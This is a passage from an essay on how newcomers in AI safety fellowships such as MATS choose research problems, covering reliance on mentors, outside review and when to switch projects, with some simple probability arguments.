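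Several people in the article defend the present system, mostly because it is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. When Alex Altair was recently choosing people for a small research team, he found it far easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. And because the field is small and most academics dismissed it until recently, it was almost bound to become close-knit.

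These are good reasons for the field to have its own institutions, but those institutions could still narrow the choice of problems. Altair's reason suggests how, because people who already know each other have often learned from the same mentors. However, the article offers little evidence that traditional institutions would spread researchers across more problems. Geneticists have universities, journals and public grants, yet still concentrate heavily on a small set of familiar genes.

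The best argument for involving outsiders may be that they make different mistakes. In the example of the 20 newcomers, adding a second mentor with no better judgement than the first cuts the chance that everyone chooses badly from 30% to 9%, provided the two make mistakes independently. An academic who has never met the first mentor probably comes closer to that independence than a colleague in the same office.

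Mentors who work at AI companies may also avoid offering some projects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications affects which projects people are willing to take on, since few want to spend months on something they can't release. This is one anonymous account of one company, but a fellow can easily ask a mentor which good projects the mentor couldn't offer, if any.

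### Using a mentor's judgement without depending on it

Many fellows already have more than one adviser. In the joint MATS stream, some projects have co-mentors, who can be as involved as the main mentor. These co-mentors asked to join the project, so they already like it. They may give excellent advice on how to carry it out, but their approval is weak evidence that it was worth choosing. A fellow would learn more about that from someone who heard the same pitch and wasn't interested. The research managers who meet most fellows every week are another option, since they help with strategy and did not propose the project.

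Nanda advises newcomers who are looking for a mentor on their own to write to a paper's first author, who is often junior and has time to reply, rather than to the famous researcher listed last. He suggests this because it is more likely to work, but if many newcomers did it, they would also be spread across more mentors.

Besides checking feasibility, a fellow could use a trial week to try two projects from mentors who disagree about what matters, and ask each mentor what is wrong with the other's project. For outside review, the fellow only needs to send a one-page summary to an academic in the nearest established field. The academic can read it in ten minutes and say whether someone has already done the work and which simple method it would have to beat. This review takes a few days, so it avoids the delay that Hobbhahn complains about.

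Fellows also need a set date to reconsider their choice of problem. MATS expects them to become more independent as the programme goes on, and they traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. The extension is a natural time to move to a problem of one's own, but it is easy to continue the first project because it is usually unfinished and the mentor still likes it. A fellow who does so could spend well over a year on a problem they picked after a week's trial.

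To make switching problems less of a setback, a fellow might keep the methods they have learned and change only the question. Someone who has spent three months building a deception detector for a mentor could use the same skills to find out where such detectors fail.

The written predictions can help a fellow decide how much to defer by then. If a newcomer is right 55% of the time and the mentor 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 48% of choices between two options, and the mentor will be right in about two-thirds of those cases. If the newcomer becomes as good as the mentor, each will be right in half of them. The fellow can therefore record who turned out to be right each time they disagreed. By the standard used earlier for judging researchers, distinguishing a mentor who is right two-thirds of the time from one who is right half the time takes about 78 settled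 disagreements. At five predictions a week, that takes seven or eight months, which is longer than the fellowship but possible with an extension. Nearly all of those disagreements will be about experiments, because the ones about which problem to choose won't be settled by then.
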